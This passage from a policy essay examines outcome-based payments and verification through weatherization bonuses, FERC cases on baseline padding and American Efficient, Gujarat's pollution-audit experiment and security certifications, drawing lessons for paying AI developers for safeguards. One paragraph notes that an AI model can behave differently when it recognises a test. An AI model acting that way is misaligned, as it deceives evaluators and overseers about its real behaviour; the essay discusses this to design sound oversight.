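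The best evidence that paying contractors for results improves the work comes from a field experiment in Illinois. *Incentive-Based Pay and Building Decarbonization* (Christensen, Francisco and Myers, 2025) starts from the same shortfall that appeared in Michigan and attributes part of it to underperforming contractors. The researchers worked with the state's branch of the weatherization programme on jobs in 2018 and 2019. According to J-PAL's *The Effect of Incentive-Based Pay in the Weatherization Assistance Program*, the software that assigned work orders also randomly assigned each job a high bonus, a low bonus or only the usual fixed payment. The contract stated the bonus. The sample of 1,698 contracts excluded Cook County because Chicago already had performance pay, according to NBER's *Contractor Incentives Improve Performance of Weatherization Program*.

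The bonuses rewarded crews for exceeding a target for air sealing, which means closing the gaps through which a house leaks warm air. An inspector can measure tightness on the day the job ends, using a powerful fan mounted in a doorway, so the contractor does not have to wait a year for the family's gas bills or worry that the family will use more energy, for example by buying a hot tub. According to J-PAL, the researchers then tracked how airtight the homes became, how often inspectors called contractors back to fix defects, and how much energy the households used. The call-backs matter because a crew paid for tightness could neglect other work, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder rushes the job once the owner pays for speed.

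The bonuses raised natural gas savings by 24 percent. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each dollar invested in them produced between \$5.39 and \$14.53 of social benefits. *Can Incentive-Based Pay Increase the Marginal Value of Public Spending* (Christensen, Francisco and Myers, 2022), an earlier version of the study, reports that the social benefits of the jobs with bonuses rose from 0.72 to 1.2, apparently per dollar spent, which would turn a loss into a gain. Returns on the programme's total spending rose less, by 10 to 20 percent. The effects were larger among the better contractors, which suggests that the bonuses gave skilled crews a reason to use their skill and did less for unskilled ones.

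These are good results, but they suggest that performance pay can close only part of the shortfall. A 24 percent increase in Michigan's savings would have raised them from about 30 to about 37 percent of the projection. The two states' programmes differ, and a larger bonus on more kinds of work might do more, but the comparison suggests that bad forecasts account for more of the gap than lazy crews do. Paying for metered savings still helps when the forecast is bad, because the payer stops buying savings that never existed.

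The Illinois bonus rewarded a proxy, the result of a fan test, which made it vulnerable to Goodhart's law. It worked because the researchers could check the proxy against gas bills and confirm that tighter houses burned less gas. A payment for AI safeguards that withstand attack would also reward a proxy, but there is not yet a measure like the gas bills to check it against.

### Changes that had nothing to do with the work

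The Oregon pilot was under way when the pandemic arrived in March 2020 and changed energy use in ways that had nothing to do with the upgrades. Suppose the house in the worked example still saved 1,200 kWh from its insulation, but the family was now at home all day and used an extra 10 percent, or 1,040 kWh. The contractor would get credit for only 160 kWh. An office building, meanwhile, might have used a third less electricity because nobody was in it, and a contractor who had changed a few light fittings the previous autumn could have claimed the whole reduction as savings.

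A comparison group corrects much of this. If untreated homes also used 10 percent more, the analyst raises the house's prediction from 10,400 to 11,440 kWh, subtracts the 10,240 it actually used, and gets 1,200 again. This works only if the untreated homes reacted in the same way as the treated ones. People who buy heat pumps may well have been more likely to have jobs they could do from home. If so, their use rose by more than their neighbours' and the programme still looks worse than it was.

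Free riders are harder to remove, because their savings are real. A family that was going to replace its furnace anyway collects the incentive, and the meter records lower use. If 30 of 100 families do this and each treated home saves 1,200 kWh, the programme pays for 120,000 kWh of savings but causes only 84,000. Comparison homes correct for a small part of this, since a few of them will also replace their furnaces that year. If 3 percent do, the adjustment is 36 kWh per home, when it should be 360. The adjustment is too small because families joined the programme to get new equipment, which most comparison families did not want.

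One way around this is to compare participants with people who wanted the same thing but have not yet received it. In a second analysis, Fowlie and colleagues compared homes that the Michigan agencies had weatherized with homes whose owners had applied but were still untreated when the data ended. The sample was 7,304 applicants, of whom 40 percent had received the work. The weatherized homes had used significantly less gas than the others even before the work. The researchers also worried about timing, since a family may push its application harder when it expects another child or when somebody has lost a job and will be at home. The family's energy use would then rise, making the insulation look less effective than it is. Fowlie and colleagues adjusted for the differences they could observe. They used random assignment to address the differences they could not observe, but it cost over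 \$1,000 for each extra household that joined.

Contractors also create a selection problem. If pay depends on kWh saved, they have reason to look for large, leaky houses with high bills. Up to a point this is what the payer wants, because a dollar spent there saves more. But a high bill can be temporary. Suppose a house normally uses 10,000 kWh but used 12,000 last year because relatives were staying. A model fitted to last year's readings predicts about 12,000 for next year. When the relatives leave, use returns to 10,000, and the contractor earns a credit for 2,000 kWh without doing any work. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law from Manheim and Garrabrant's list, and a contractor can trigger it in good faith just by advertising to households with high bills. Choosing comparison homes whose use was equally high last year removes most of the error, because their use also tends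 to return to normal.

Federal weatherization rules recommend giving priority to homes with elderly residents, disabled people or children, and to families that spend a large share of their income on energy. But a pensioner who heats only one room has very little gas to save, so under a flat rate per unit saved, contractors would have little reason to work on her house. A payer that wants to reach homes like hers has to offer more per unit for them and check which homes qualify.

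A programme has to exclude some homes from the calculation because a new family moves in, the owner installs solar panels or buys an electric car, or there are too few past readings to fit a model. These are fair reasons, but the timing of the decision matters. If the work saved nothing in 100 homes, with the usual scatter of 1,560 kWh, and a contractor found excuses to remove the worst quarter after seeing the results, the remaining 75 would show an average saving of about 660 kWh. So a programme needs to fix its exclusion rules before anybody sees the results, and it should publish how many homes it excluded. Similarly, an AI company's report that its model passed nine evaluations is much more informative if readers know how many the company ran.

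### Padding the baseline

Nobody in these examples set out to deceive the payer. Efficiency programmes are fairly hard to cheat, since a family would have to waste electricity for a year to raise its baseline. Cheating is much more tempting in programmes that pay for brief cuts, where the baseline may depend on a few days of use or on the hour before the cut. Grid operators, which balance electricity supply and demand across a region, run programmes like this, paying customers to use less when power is short.

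The best-known case involves Camden Yards, the baseball stadium in Baltimore. Enerwise enrolled the Maryland Stadium Authority in a programme run by the grid operator PJM Interconnection, in which participants promised to cut their electricity use by a set amount and had to prove in a test that they could. According to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US regulator of wholesale electricity markets, the stadium raised its use before the test, partly by turning on its lights, so that the cut would look larger. In 2013 Enerwise settled, paying a civil penalty of \$780,000 and returning about \$20,700 in profits.

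FERC's case against the Rumford Paper Company, in Maine, involved more money and a cleverer use of the rules. The mill generated much of its own electricity and bought the rest from the grid. New England's programme paid large customers for buying less than a baseline, which it calculated from their purchases over a few initial days. FERC's enforcement staff alleged that the mill ran its generators at a lower level during those days, so that it bought more power than usual, then returned to normal operation and collected payment for a reduction it had not made.

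Suppose a paper mill needs 80 megawatts and normally generates 70, so it buys 10. During the baseline days it generates only 40 and buys 40. Afterwards it generates 70 again and buys 10, so it appears to have cut its demand by 30 megawatts, although its paper machines have run at the same rate throughout.

The padding was expensive, since the mill had to buy power that it could have made more cheaply, but it only had to do so briefly. Suppose padding costs $k$ per megawatt per day for $d$ days and the programme then pays $p$ per megawatt per day for $T$ days. The scheme is profitable whenever

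$$pT > kd$$

Padding the baseline for 5 days to be paid for 200 is profitable even if a day of padding costs almost 40 times what a day of "reduction" earns. A baseline that kept updating would have ended this quickly, but New England's left out days on which the customer had sold a reduction, because usage on those days was supposed to be unusually low. By offering reductions at the lowest allowed price, a customer could sell one nearly every day and keep the inflated baseline frozen. In 2013 Rumford settled with FERC for a \$10 million penalty and about \$2.8 million in repayment.

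The obvious remedies are to use a long history from before the customer knew that a payment was coming, and to meter what the mill consumes as well as what it buys. The same temptation would exist if a government rewarded AI developers for improving on their own earlier results, since a company could enter a weak filter in the first round of tests. A fixed pass mark removes that temptation, but the government would also pay every developer that would have passed anyway. A North Carolina company built a business on selling results that would have happened anyway.

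### American Efficient

PJM runs the power grid for over 67 million people, from the mid-Atlantic coast to Illinois. It buys power and also holds capacity auctions, in which it pays suppliers to commit to providing power in the future. A region that needs less power needs fewer power plants, so in 2009 FERC let efficiency projects sell their reductions in these auctions alongside the plants. A qualifying project had to be "designed to achieve" a continuous reduction that PJM's forecast of peak demand did not already include, and its equipment had to be more efficient than building codes and appliance standards required.

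American Efficient, based in Durham, entered PJM's market in 2014. According to FERC's order of April 2026, the company bought sales data from retailers, distributors and manufacturers and claimed the energy savings of the products they had sold, without installing anything itself. One product was a \$10,619 refrigerator at Home Depot. American Efficient sent the retailer fifteen cents for each one sold and, on that basis, claimed the right to sell the refrigerator's savings to PJM. The buyer, who knew nothing about this, paid for the refrigerator and then paid again, through the electricity bill, for the savings it produced.

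The company did this for more than a billion items. Over 11 years it sold over 20 gigawatts of capacity, an average of nearly two nuclear reactors' output each year, and received some \$500 million from PJM. That is less than 50 cents an item, so no single sale would have looked worth investigating. In some years about a third of its capacity in a particular market came from what it called "historicals", products its partners had sold before they had any agreement with it, so a fifteen-cent incentive could not have caused those purchases.

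FERC concluded that the company was not entitled to the money for three reasons. The company told the grid operators it had contractual rights to the savings, but it never did. Its programme was not designed to achieve a reduction, which FERC interpreted to mean savings that would not otherwise occur. It also manipulated the market by hiding facts that would have made PJM look more closely, including how small its payments to retailers were.

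On the second point, the company argued that its payments made efficient products slightly more profitable and so encouraged shops to sell them. FERC answered mostly with the company's own words. A manager had written in 2018 that "we do not need to provide additionality" (the industry's term for savings that the programme causes). A former policy director testified that the firm was only calculating efficiency that was already happening. The company also never required shops to spend the money on promotion and never regularly checked whether sales had risen.

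The company's earlier, franker reading of the rules has some merit. PJM's definition compares equipment with codes and standards, and by that baseline an efficient refrigerator saves energy regardless of why somebody bought it. A payer that uses such a baseline without subtracting free riders will attract a seller who offers only free riders' savings. The words "designed to achieve" were supposed to exclude those savings, but they describe an intention, which is much harder to verify than a meter reading, and for years nobody at PJM established what the intention was.

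The buyers' checks relied heavily on what the seller told them. New England's grid operator said it had let American Efficient into its market only because it relied on statements that later proved false, and it eventually found "no discernable benefit" in the programme. It disqualified the company, as did MISO, the operator for much of the Midwest. American Efficient did not challenge either ruling and decided not to mention them to PJM, its largest market, for fear that doing so would "poke the bear". If the three buyers had shared their findings, the payments might have stopped years earlier. The cases that reached FERC came from the market monitors, independent watchdogs attached to PJM and MISO, and FERC's investigation began only in 2021.

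FERC ordered the company to return \$407.7 million to PJM and \$2.1 million to MISO, plus interest, and to pay a \$722 million civil penalty. According to Stretto's *American Efficient* (2026), FERC had already approved a rule change in 2024 that ended efficiency payments in PJM's capacity auctions, and a federal appeals court upheld the change in 2026. Honest efficiency projects therefore lost this income too.

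The money may be hard to recover because American Efficient, which denies wrongdoing, filed for bankruptcy on 18 July 2026. *North Carolina Energy Company Accused of Fraud Files for Bankruptcy* (Sorg, 2026) reports liabilities of \$1.4 billion against assets of \$1 million to \$10 million. Stretto's case data give assets of \$400 million, but Carolina Journal's *Durham energy firm files bankruptcy after \$1.1B FERC fraud order* also describes debts more than 100 times the top of the company's estimated asset range. If the smaller figure is right, PJM's customers will recover at most a few cents on the dollar. Recapture can return only what the recipient still has, and this company kept selling for over a decade while the claim against it grew.

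In August PJM asked the bankruptcy court to replace the company's management with a trustee. It argued that the people who ran the scheme could not be trusted to look after what was left, and that the company's own 13-week budget showed no income except a proposed loan from an affiliate. American Efficient is also suing FERC, arguing that the agency's penalty process violates the right to a jury trial. Steptoe's *District Court Rules That FERC Enforcement Proceedings Do Not Violate the Constitutional* explains that a federal judge refused in November 2025 to halt the proceedings because the law allows a court to review the case afresh. The suit was still pending in July 2026, and as of 22 July FERC's public records showed no court action by the agency to enforce the civil penalty.

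The most recent ruling, on 23 October 2026, concerned a much smaller sum. The bankruptcy judge denied American Efficient's request to sanction PJM for refusing to hand over \$800,000 in interest (Geoghegan, 2026, *Grid Operator Defeats American Efficient's Ch. 11 Sanction Bid*).

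## Pollution audits in Gujarat and who pays the auditor

American Efficient supplied the evidence for its own savings, and its buyers mostly trusted it. Outside auditors don't necessarily solve this problem. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These audits had been going on for more than a decade when the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan checked the reports and found that many were false.

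### Plants that hired their own auditors

The audits began after farmers sued the state in 1995 for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by 3ie, a non-profit that funds studies of public programmes, including this one. The Gujarat High Court responded by ordering highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which regulates about 20,000 plants and lacked the staff to inspect them all. Auditors visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons and sampled its waste water and boiler smoke.

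The court had foreseen the conflict of interest, so an audit team could take at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The Board recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off any auditor that filed false reports. Plants still shopped around. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* puts the average cost of a full audit at 40,000 rupees (about \$800), but plants were paying about 24,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, some auditors presumably skipped some samples. The Board considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

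### Four changes at once

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment covering all 473 plants eligible for this kind of audit around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Most were textile factories. The researchers randomly placed 233 plants in a new system for the 2009 and 2010 audits and left 240 in the old one.

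In the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, regardless of the findings. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits, which Duflo and colleagues call back-checks, to repeat 20 percent of the readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor. The auditors knew the probability of a back-check but not the date.

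In the second year, the researchers also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy. For each pollutant $p$ they calculated

$$\Delta_p = \frac{\text{auditor's reading} - \text{back-check reading}}{\text{standard deviation of back-check readings}}$$

and averaged the results into one score per auditor, with water and air counting equally. (The standard deviation measures how widely readings typically spread around their average.) The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, so the average stayed at 45,000.

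Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system. The auditors there did not expect the checks, and the results did not affect anyone's pay. This gave the researchers an independent measure of how false the ordinary reports were.

### Readings just under the limit

The legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in boiler smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 73 percent of plants emitted between 75 and 100 percent of the limit and 7 percent exceeded it. The back-checks found 19 percent of plants in that range and 59 percent over the limit.

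The auditors' readings bunched just under the limit, but the back-checks did not. Bunching alone doesn't prove fraud, because readings would also bunch if plants spent only enough on filters to comply, or if officials had set a limit that most plants could meet. In either case, the back-checks would have bunched too. The auditors also reported too few very clean plants. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a number just below the limit was cheaper than taking a proper sample.

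The following shares, for all pollutants together, come from their regression estimates.

| | Within the limit, by back-check | Within the limit, by auditor's report |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 56% | 85% |
| New system | 62% | 67% |

False reports of compliance fell by roughly 80 percent, from 29 in every 100 readings to about 5. But auditors in the new system still reported 39 percent of particulate readings as just under the limit, compared with 14 percent in the back-checks.

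For a government that pays on audit results, the more useful figure is how often illegal readings passed. Assuming the auditors never failed a clean reading, they passed about 65 percent of illegal ones under the old system and 14 percent under the new one. In the earlier example, a payment had to close a gap of \$200 million between a safe and an unsafe AI developer. To do that, the government would have to offer about \$570 million with the old auditors' error rate and about \$230 million with the new auditors' rate. The \$570 million estimate is too low, because the calculation treats false passes as random, whereas a Gujarat plant could look for an auditor who would provide one.

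### What the plants did

From April to July 2011, about six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Plants in the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. Most of the difference was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower. Air pollution was only slightly lower, and that difference may have been due to chance.

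Biochemical oxygen demand measures how badly waste water depletes the oxygen in a river. At plants whose waste water received no further treatment elsewhere, it averaged 191 milligrams per litre in the back-checks, against a limit of 30, with a standard deviation of 203. A fall of 0.30 standard deviations would be about 60 milligrams per litre, or twice the limit. Yet the share of all readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. A plant that cuts its reading from 400 to 300 discharges much less pollution but is still at ten times the limit.

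Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest fifth of readings, which fits how the Board enforced the limit. It threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10 percent of cases when a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, and in more than 70 percent when it was over ten times. A more truthful report therefore made little difference to a plant slightly over the limit. A payment for meeting the legal limit would have rewarded almost none of this improvement, so a payer that wants the worst performers to improve also needs to pay for partial progress.

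A few very high readings at plants in the old system account for some of the average effect. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top half percent of readings, the estimate fell from 0.21 to 0.14 standard deviations, and when they capped the top 1 percent, it fell to 0.11. They argue that the high readings were genuine, because those plants had violated the rules before and other samples taken there were also far above average. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports a 28 percent cut in emissions, but I trust the article's figure in standard deviations more. Duflo and colleagues estimate benefits of \$7,300 per plant and costs of \$1,300, but call these numbers "far from definitive".

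### Which change did the work

Every plant in the new system got the whole package, and the sample was too small to test each part separately, so the experiment measured only the combined effect. The evidence on individual parts is weaker. It is best for accuracy pay, because that part started a year after the others.

In plants under the new system, the pollution that auditors reported fell from season to season during 2009, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. Reports under the old system showed no such jump. Duflo and colleagues attribute the jump to the pay, which assumes that nothing else changed for those plants at the same time. But the researchers had also just shown the auditors how the formula scored their first-year readings, which alone might have made some of them more careful.

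The evidence on back-checks is more limited. Auditors who had recently had a back-check at a plant in the old system reported more accurately in that system, perhaps because they realised somebody might check their work there too.

Higher fees alone probably did little to make audits more truthful. Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked in the old and new systems at the same time. The same firms reported more truthfully in the new one, so better auditors can't explain the difference. This also suggests that extra income did not make a firm honest, since the firm had that income whichever system it was working in. Doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than the old practice, while the average fee rose by only 21,000, so an auditor would usually have made more money by inventing the numbers if nobody checked.

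The experiment didn't test random assignment of auditors separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other, because back-checks are weak if a plant can still hire an auditor known for leniency, and random assignment fails if the fee doesn't cover laboratory costs.

A reform in Italy comes closer to testing the lottery. Until 2011, Italian mayors chose the auditors who reviewed their towns' budgets. The national government then replaced the mayors' choice with a random draw, and each town switched when its auditor's term expired, between 2012 and 2015. In *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, Vannutelli (2022) compared towns that had already switched with towns that were still waiting. After the reform, the share of auditors who lived in the town they audited fell from 31 percent to under 1 percent, and the share who shared a surname with a local politician fell from 7 percent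 to 1 percent.

Towns with a randomly drawn auditor increased their net budget surplus by 8 percent and their debt repayments by 9 percent. They did it by collecting more property tax from people who had been avoiding it. Independence seems to help even without back-checks, since there were none. But the reform also ended reappointment and brought in thousands of new auditors, which probably accounts for part of the gain. The effect was larger where the outgoing auditor was in a first term and could have hoped for a second.

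A lottery can also assign an auditor who knows less. In another version of the study, Vannutelli found that the benefits grew with the auditor's expertise, which suggests a trade-off between impartiality and expertise.

### The rule that Gujarat adopted

The Board's leaders approved the new system in 2012, but it did not start until 2015 because the High Court, which had created the audits, had to agree to any change. New software then began assigning auditors at random, and the Board fixed their fees. J-PAL's press release *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that the auditors' work would also be double-checked. According to 3ie, however, Board officials in 2019 were still checking the reports by reading them, and nobody was repeating the measurements at the plants. A former official said the Board had adopted only the few suggestions that were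 workable.

Gujarat kept the random assignment of auditors but dropped the back-checks that had revealed the fraud. Without them, the Board cannot easily tell whether the auditors it assigns are truthful, and 3ie reports no new measurement of their accuracy. The experiment lasted two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the effects might fade, for example if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

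Regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh studied the system but did not adopt it, partly because those states had no third-party auditors to reform. Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025) reports that the national rules introduced that year assign auditors at random. Policy Circle's commentary *Environment Audit Rules 2025* lists random assignment, pooled fees and repeat audits among the things still needed, so the assignment rule may be less settled than Vision IAS's summary implies.

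### Repeating a reading and repeating a judgement

Smoke audits may be easier to check than assessments of AI safeguards. A technician takes an air sample from a chimney by hand in 30 to 45 minutes, according to Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues' *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a separate report on the experiment. Another technician can repeat the measurement with the same equipment the next week, and if the repeat readings keep differing from the originals in the same direction, somebody is probably cheating. Deciding whether an AI developer's safeguards are adequate takes judgement, so two assessors may honestly disagree.

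The objection is weakest for fixed tests. If an assessor reports that a filter blocked 970 of 1,000 listed attacks, another team can check the result by running the same attacks. In one respect this is easier than repeating a smoke reading, because smoke varies with the day's production and a stored copy of a model does not change. But the second team needs proof that the developer gave it the same copy.

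The plants knew in advance when the auditor was coming, so they could run their scrubbers or ease off the boilers that day. Similarly, an AI model can behave differently when it recognises a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A surprise visit keeps a factory from preparing, but repeating a test that a model recognises would produce the same misleading score.

The objection is much stronger when assessors look for weaknesses that nobody has listed. Suppose a filter has a serious flaw that a competent team finds half the time in a week. An honest assessor misses it half the time, and a back-checker finds it in half of those cases, so the back-check contradicts an honest assessor's report 25 percent of the time. An assessor who never looked and reported no flaws is caught 50 percent of the time. If competent teams found the flaw 90 percent of the time, these figures would be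 9 and 90 percent, and the payer could learn a lot from a single re-test. At 50 percent, the payer needs many re-tests to tell laziness from bad luck, and there are only a handful of frontier developers to run them on.

If assessors here were paid for agreeing with a back-checker, as under the Gujarat formula, they might try the standard attacks and skip an unusual one that might have mattered. Paying for flaws that a second team can reproduce would be better, since a working attack is easy to confirm even when it was hard to find.

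Another option, from theoretical work by Rahman that Duflo and colleagues cite, is for the payer to secretly change the thing under inspection and see whether the inspector reports the change. For an AI safeguard, the developer could disable one protection in a copy of the system, under the government's supervision, and an assessor who passed that copy would have to explain why. This would catch assessors who do not look, but it would reveal little about how well they can find flaws that nobody planted.

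The changes to how auditors are chosen and paid carry over more easily, because they don't depend on a repeatable measurement. The Italian auditors were also making judgements. Companies choose and pay the certifiers of their computer security, much as the Gujarat plants chose and paid their auditors. A rule on auditor independence for AI that required only rotation and disqualification would repeat the safeguards that had already failed in Gujarat.

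A lottery needs enough qualified assessors to draw from. Gujarat had 42 working audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more of them volunteered for the new system than it could use. If only three or four organisations can test a frontier model properly, a developer that draws one of them will soon draw it again, and the assessor will know this. Assessors also need time to learn how a complicated client works, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year in fields such as financial auditing. The same probably applies to AI.

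## Whether security certificates predict fewer breaches

The Gujarat researchers could check an auditor's report by sampling the same smokestack again. No single measurement shows how secure a company's computers are, so the natural way to check a security certificate is to see whether certified companies suffer fewer breaches, in which an intruder gets into their systems or data. If they do, a government could pay companies for holding the certificate and leave the testing to the certifiers.

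### What the certifiers check

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company that follows it assesses its risks, documents its controls, assigns responsibility for them and keeps reviewing the results. The 2013 edition lists 114 controls, on subjects such as access, suppliers and incidents. Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen explain in *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard* that an outside auditor first reads the company's documents and then checks whether its practice matches them. The certificate usually lasts three years, with smaller audits in between. Getting one typically takes 6 to 18 months and can cost more than €50,000.

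An ISO certificate confirms that a company has a system for managing security. *Impact of organizational security certification on operational security* (Butel, 2023) reviews criticism that auditors establish whether a process exists but pay little attention to its content. For example, a company could have a proper procedure for reviewing who may open its customer files, while the manager in charge approves the whole list in five minutes every quarter.

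Cyber Essentials, which the UK government launched in 2014, is much narrower and covers five technical controls: firewalls, secure configuration (such as changing default passwords), limits on who has access to what, malware protection, and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, a company assesses itself and a certification body verifies its answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an independent assessor also tests a sample of the company's systems. Companies must renew either certificate every year. Since October 2014, suppliers have needed the certificate for central government contracts that involve sensitive or personal information, so Britain already has a kind of outcome payment in which the benefit is the right to bid.

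The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) protects card data, and businesses must comply with it to process card payments. Its effect is hard to study because no large group of similar businesses handles cards outside the standard. Cyber Essentials allows far more comparison between certified and uncertified organisations. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible British organisations held a certificate in February 2024.

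### Investors' reactions

Much of the statistical research on ISO 27001 looks at share prices. Researchers take the day on which a company received or announced its certificate and estimate how its shares would have moved anyway. The difference is the abnormal return:

$$AR_t = R_t - (a + b M_t)$$

Here $R_t$ is the share's return on day $t$ and $M_t$ is the whole market's return. The researchers estimate $a$ and $b$ from the previous year's trading. For example, a subsidiary of the outsourcing company Capita renewed its Cyber Essentials certificate on 6 December 2017. The market's movement that day implied a rise of about 0.04 percent in Capita's shares. They rose 0.79 percent, so the abnormal return was 0.75 percent.

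Malliouris and Simpson (2019) applied this method to both certificates in *The stock market impact of information security investments*. They also describe an earlier American study by Deane and colleagues, the source of the table's first row.

| Certificates | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|
| 111 ISO 27001 announcements in the US | +0.72% over two days |
| 145 Cyber Essentials awards to large UK companies | +1.06% over six days |
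| 76 ISO 27001 awards, mostly outside the US | −1.17% over six days |

A few large rises account for most of the average return for Cyber Essentials awards. When Malliouris and Simpson limited the influence of extreme cases, the average fell from 1.06 to 0.30 percent. Only 54.5 percent of the awards came with a positive return, which is not reliably different from 50 percent.

The negative ISO result holds up better statistically, since about 70 percent of the returns were negative, but it is hard to believe that the certificates caused it. Subsidiaries received 58 of the 76 certificates. For a parent company worth \$1 billion, a 1.17 percent fall is \$11.7 million, which is a lot to attribute to one subsidiary's certificate. Özmen and colleagues describe two smaller studies, of 32 and 25 companies, that found no significant effect. Another, of 143 US-listed companies, found gains in profit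 and labour productivity.

Even if the results were consistent, a government could learn little from them about breaches. Malliouris and Simpson think investors may have welcomed Cyber Essentials because it lets a company bid for government work. Staffing, aerospace and defence companies, which often sell to governments, account for a third of the awards in their study. Research by Garg and colleagues (2025), which Özmen and colleagues also review, is more relevant because it compares companies that suffered breaches with others. It finds that certification may soften the market's reaction but does not fully prevent a share-price crash. A softer reaction helps shareholders, but not the customers whose data was stolen.

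### The 99 percent figure

The UK government has better evidence for Cyber Essentials, though the most quoted figure is overstated. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government commissioned, repeats an earlier finding that the scheme's five controls mitigate 99 percent of the weaknesses that attackers can exploit over the internet, compared with zero percent without the controls.

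The finding comes from Such, Vidler and colleagues (2015), in *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness*. They drew 200 software flaws at random from public lists for 2013 and 2014, then interviewed four small companies: a finance firm, a scientific specialist, a web developer and a hotel. For each flaw, they worked out on paper whether an outsider with freely available tools could use it against each company, with and without the five controls.

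*Basic Cyber Hygiene*, a later article by Such, Ciholas and colleagues on the same work, reports that 137 of the flaws affected at least one of the companies. The controls fully blocked 95 of these (69 percent), partly blocked 40 and did nothing about 2. The 99 percent figure counts the partly blocked flaws as successes. For 38 of those 40, protection depended on an update that the software's maker had not yet released, and the company was exposed until the update came out.

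Nobody attacked the four companies, and the researchers assumed that the companies would follow the rules almost perfectly. They also left out phishing (messages that trick staff into letting an attacker in), dishonest employees and attackers who pick a particular target. The figure of zero describes a company with none of the five controls, which is a poor baseline for an ordinary uncertified business. Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders, who thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls without the certificate. The evaluation warns that some may be overstating this, but if they are right, a payment for certification would mostly have gone to organisations that would have adopted the controls anyway.

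### Real breaches

In *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) studied successful attacks. A company that manages security for other firms gave them 50 incident reports, 45 of which had enough detail to use. For each one, they diagrammed the attacker's steps and marked where a control could have stopped the attack. The five Cyber Essentials controls alone would have stopped 17 of the 45 attacks when the researchers considered the whole opening phase, and 25 when they considered only the earliest steps of that phase. Most of the other attacks also required further measures, such as staff training or network monitoring.

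The results depend heavily on how the attacker got in. By the more generous count, the controls alone would have stopped 12 of the 13 attacks classed as exploiting software flaws but only 1 of the 15 classed as phishing. Such and colleagues were therefore largely right about the attacks they studied, but they left out phishing, where the short list of controls is weakest.

These 45 cases can't show what share of all attacks the controls stop, because an attack that a firewall blocks never becomes an incident report. The researchers also chose the control for each step after learning how the attack had gone, which is easier than choosing in advance.

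### Insurance claims

Insurance data come closer to measuring real outcomes because claims reflect losses. CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) cites a government figure that certified organisations make 80 percent fewer cyber insurance claims than organisations with the same policy and no certificate. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a speech marking the scheme's tenth anniversary, a UK government minister put the figure at 92 percent. A later UK government press release described the figure as "proving it works".

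Fewer breaches among certified organisations would not prove that certificates prevent breaches, because careful organisations are more likely to seek a certificate. Pye Tait Consulting asked organisations how worried they were about a successful attack. Those that had used Cyber Essentials averaged 5.8 out of 10, and those that had never held a certificate averaged 3.7. The scheme may have made its users more worried, but worried organisations are probably also more likely to join.

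Suppose a careful company has a 1 percent chance of making a claim in a given year, a careless one has a 5 percent chance, and certification changes neither. If 90 percent of certified companies are careful but only 20 percent of uncertified ones are, the claim rate is 1.4 percent for certified companies and 4.2 percent for uncertified ones. Certified companies then make two-thirds fewer claims, even though certification did nothing to prevent them.

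A gap of 92 percent is harder to explain by selection alone, because careless companies would have to make claims at least 12.5 times as often as careful ones. Some of the gap is therefore probably a real effect of the controls, unless the two groups also differ a great deal in size or industry. We can't tell from the published percentages how much of it is real.

Making certificates compulsory avoids part of the problem, since companies do not decide for themselves whether to join. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reports in its *Cyber Essentials FAQs* that incidents fell by around 80 percent in one large supply chain after the buyer required certificates. The buyer appears to be the wealth manager St James's Place, which required its partner firms to hold Cyber Essentials Plus. But the figure compares incidents before and after the rule, without a comparison group of companies not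 subject to it. A buyer is most likely to impose such a rule after a bad year, so incidents might well have fallen anyway.

### Adoption in form only

Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, studied a much larger set of breaches. They followed more than 5,000 US hospitals from 2005 to 2013 and matched them with 938 recorded breaches. They expected hospitals with more security systems to have fewer breaches but found no such direct effect.

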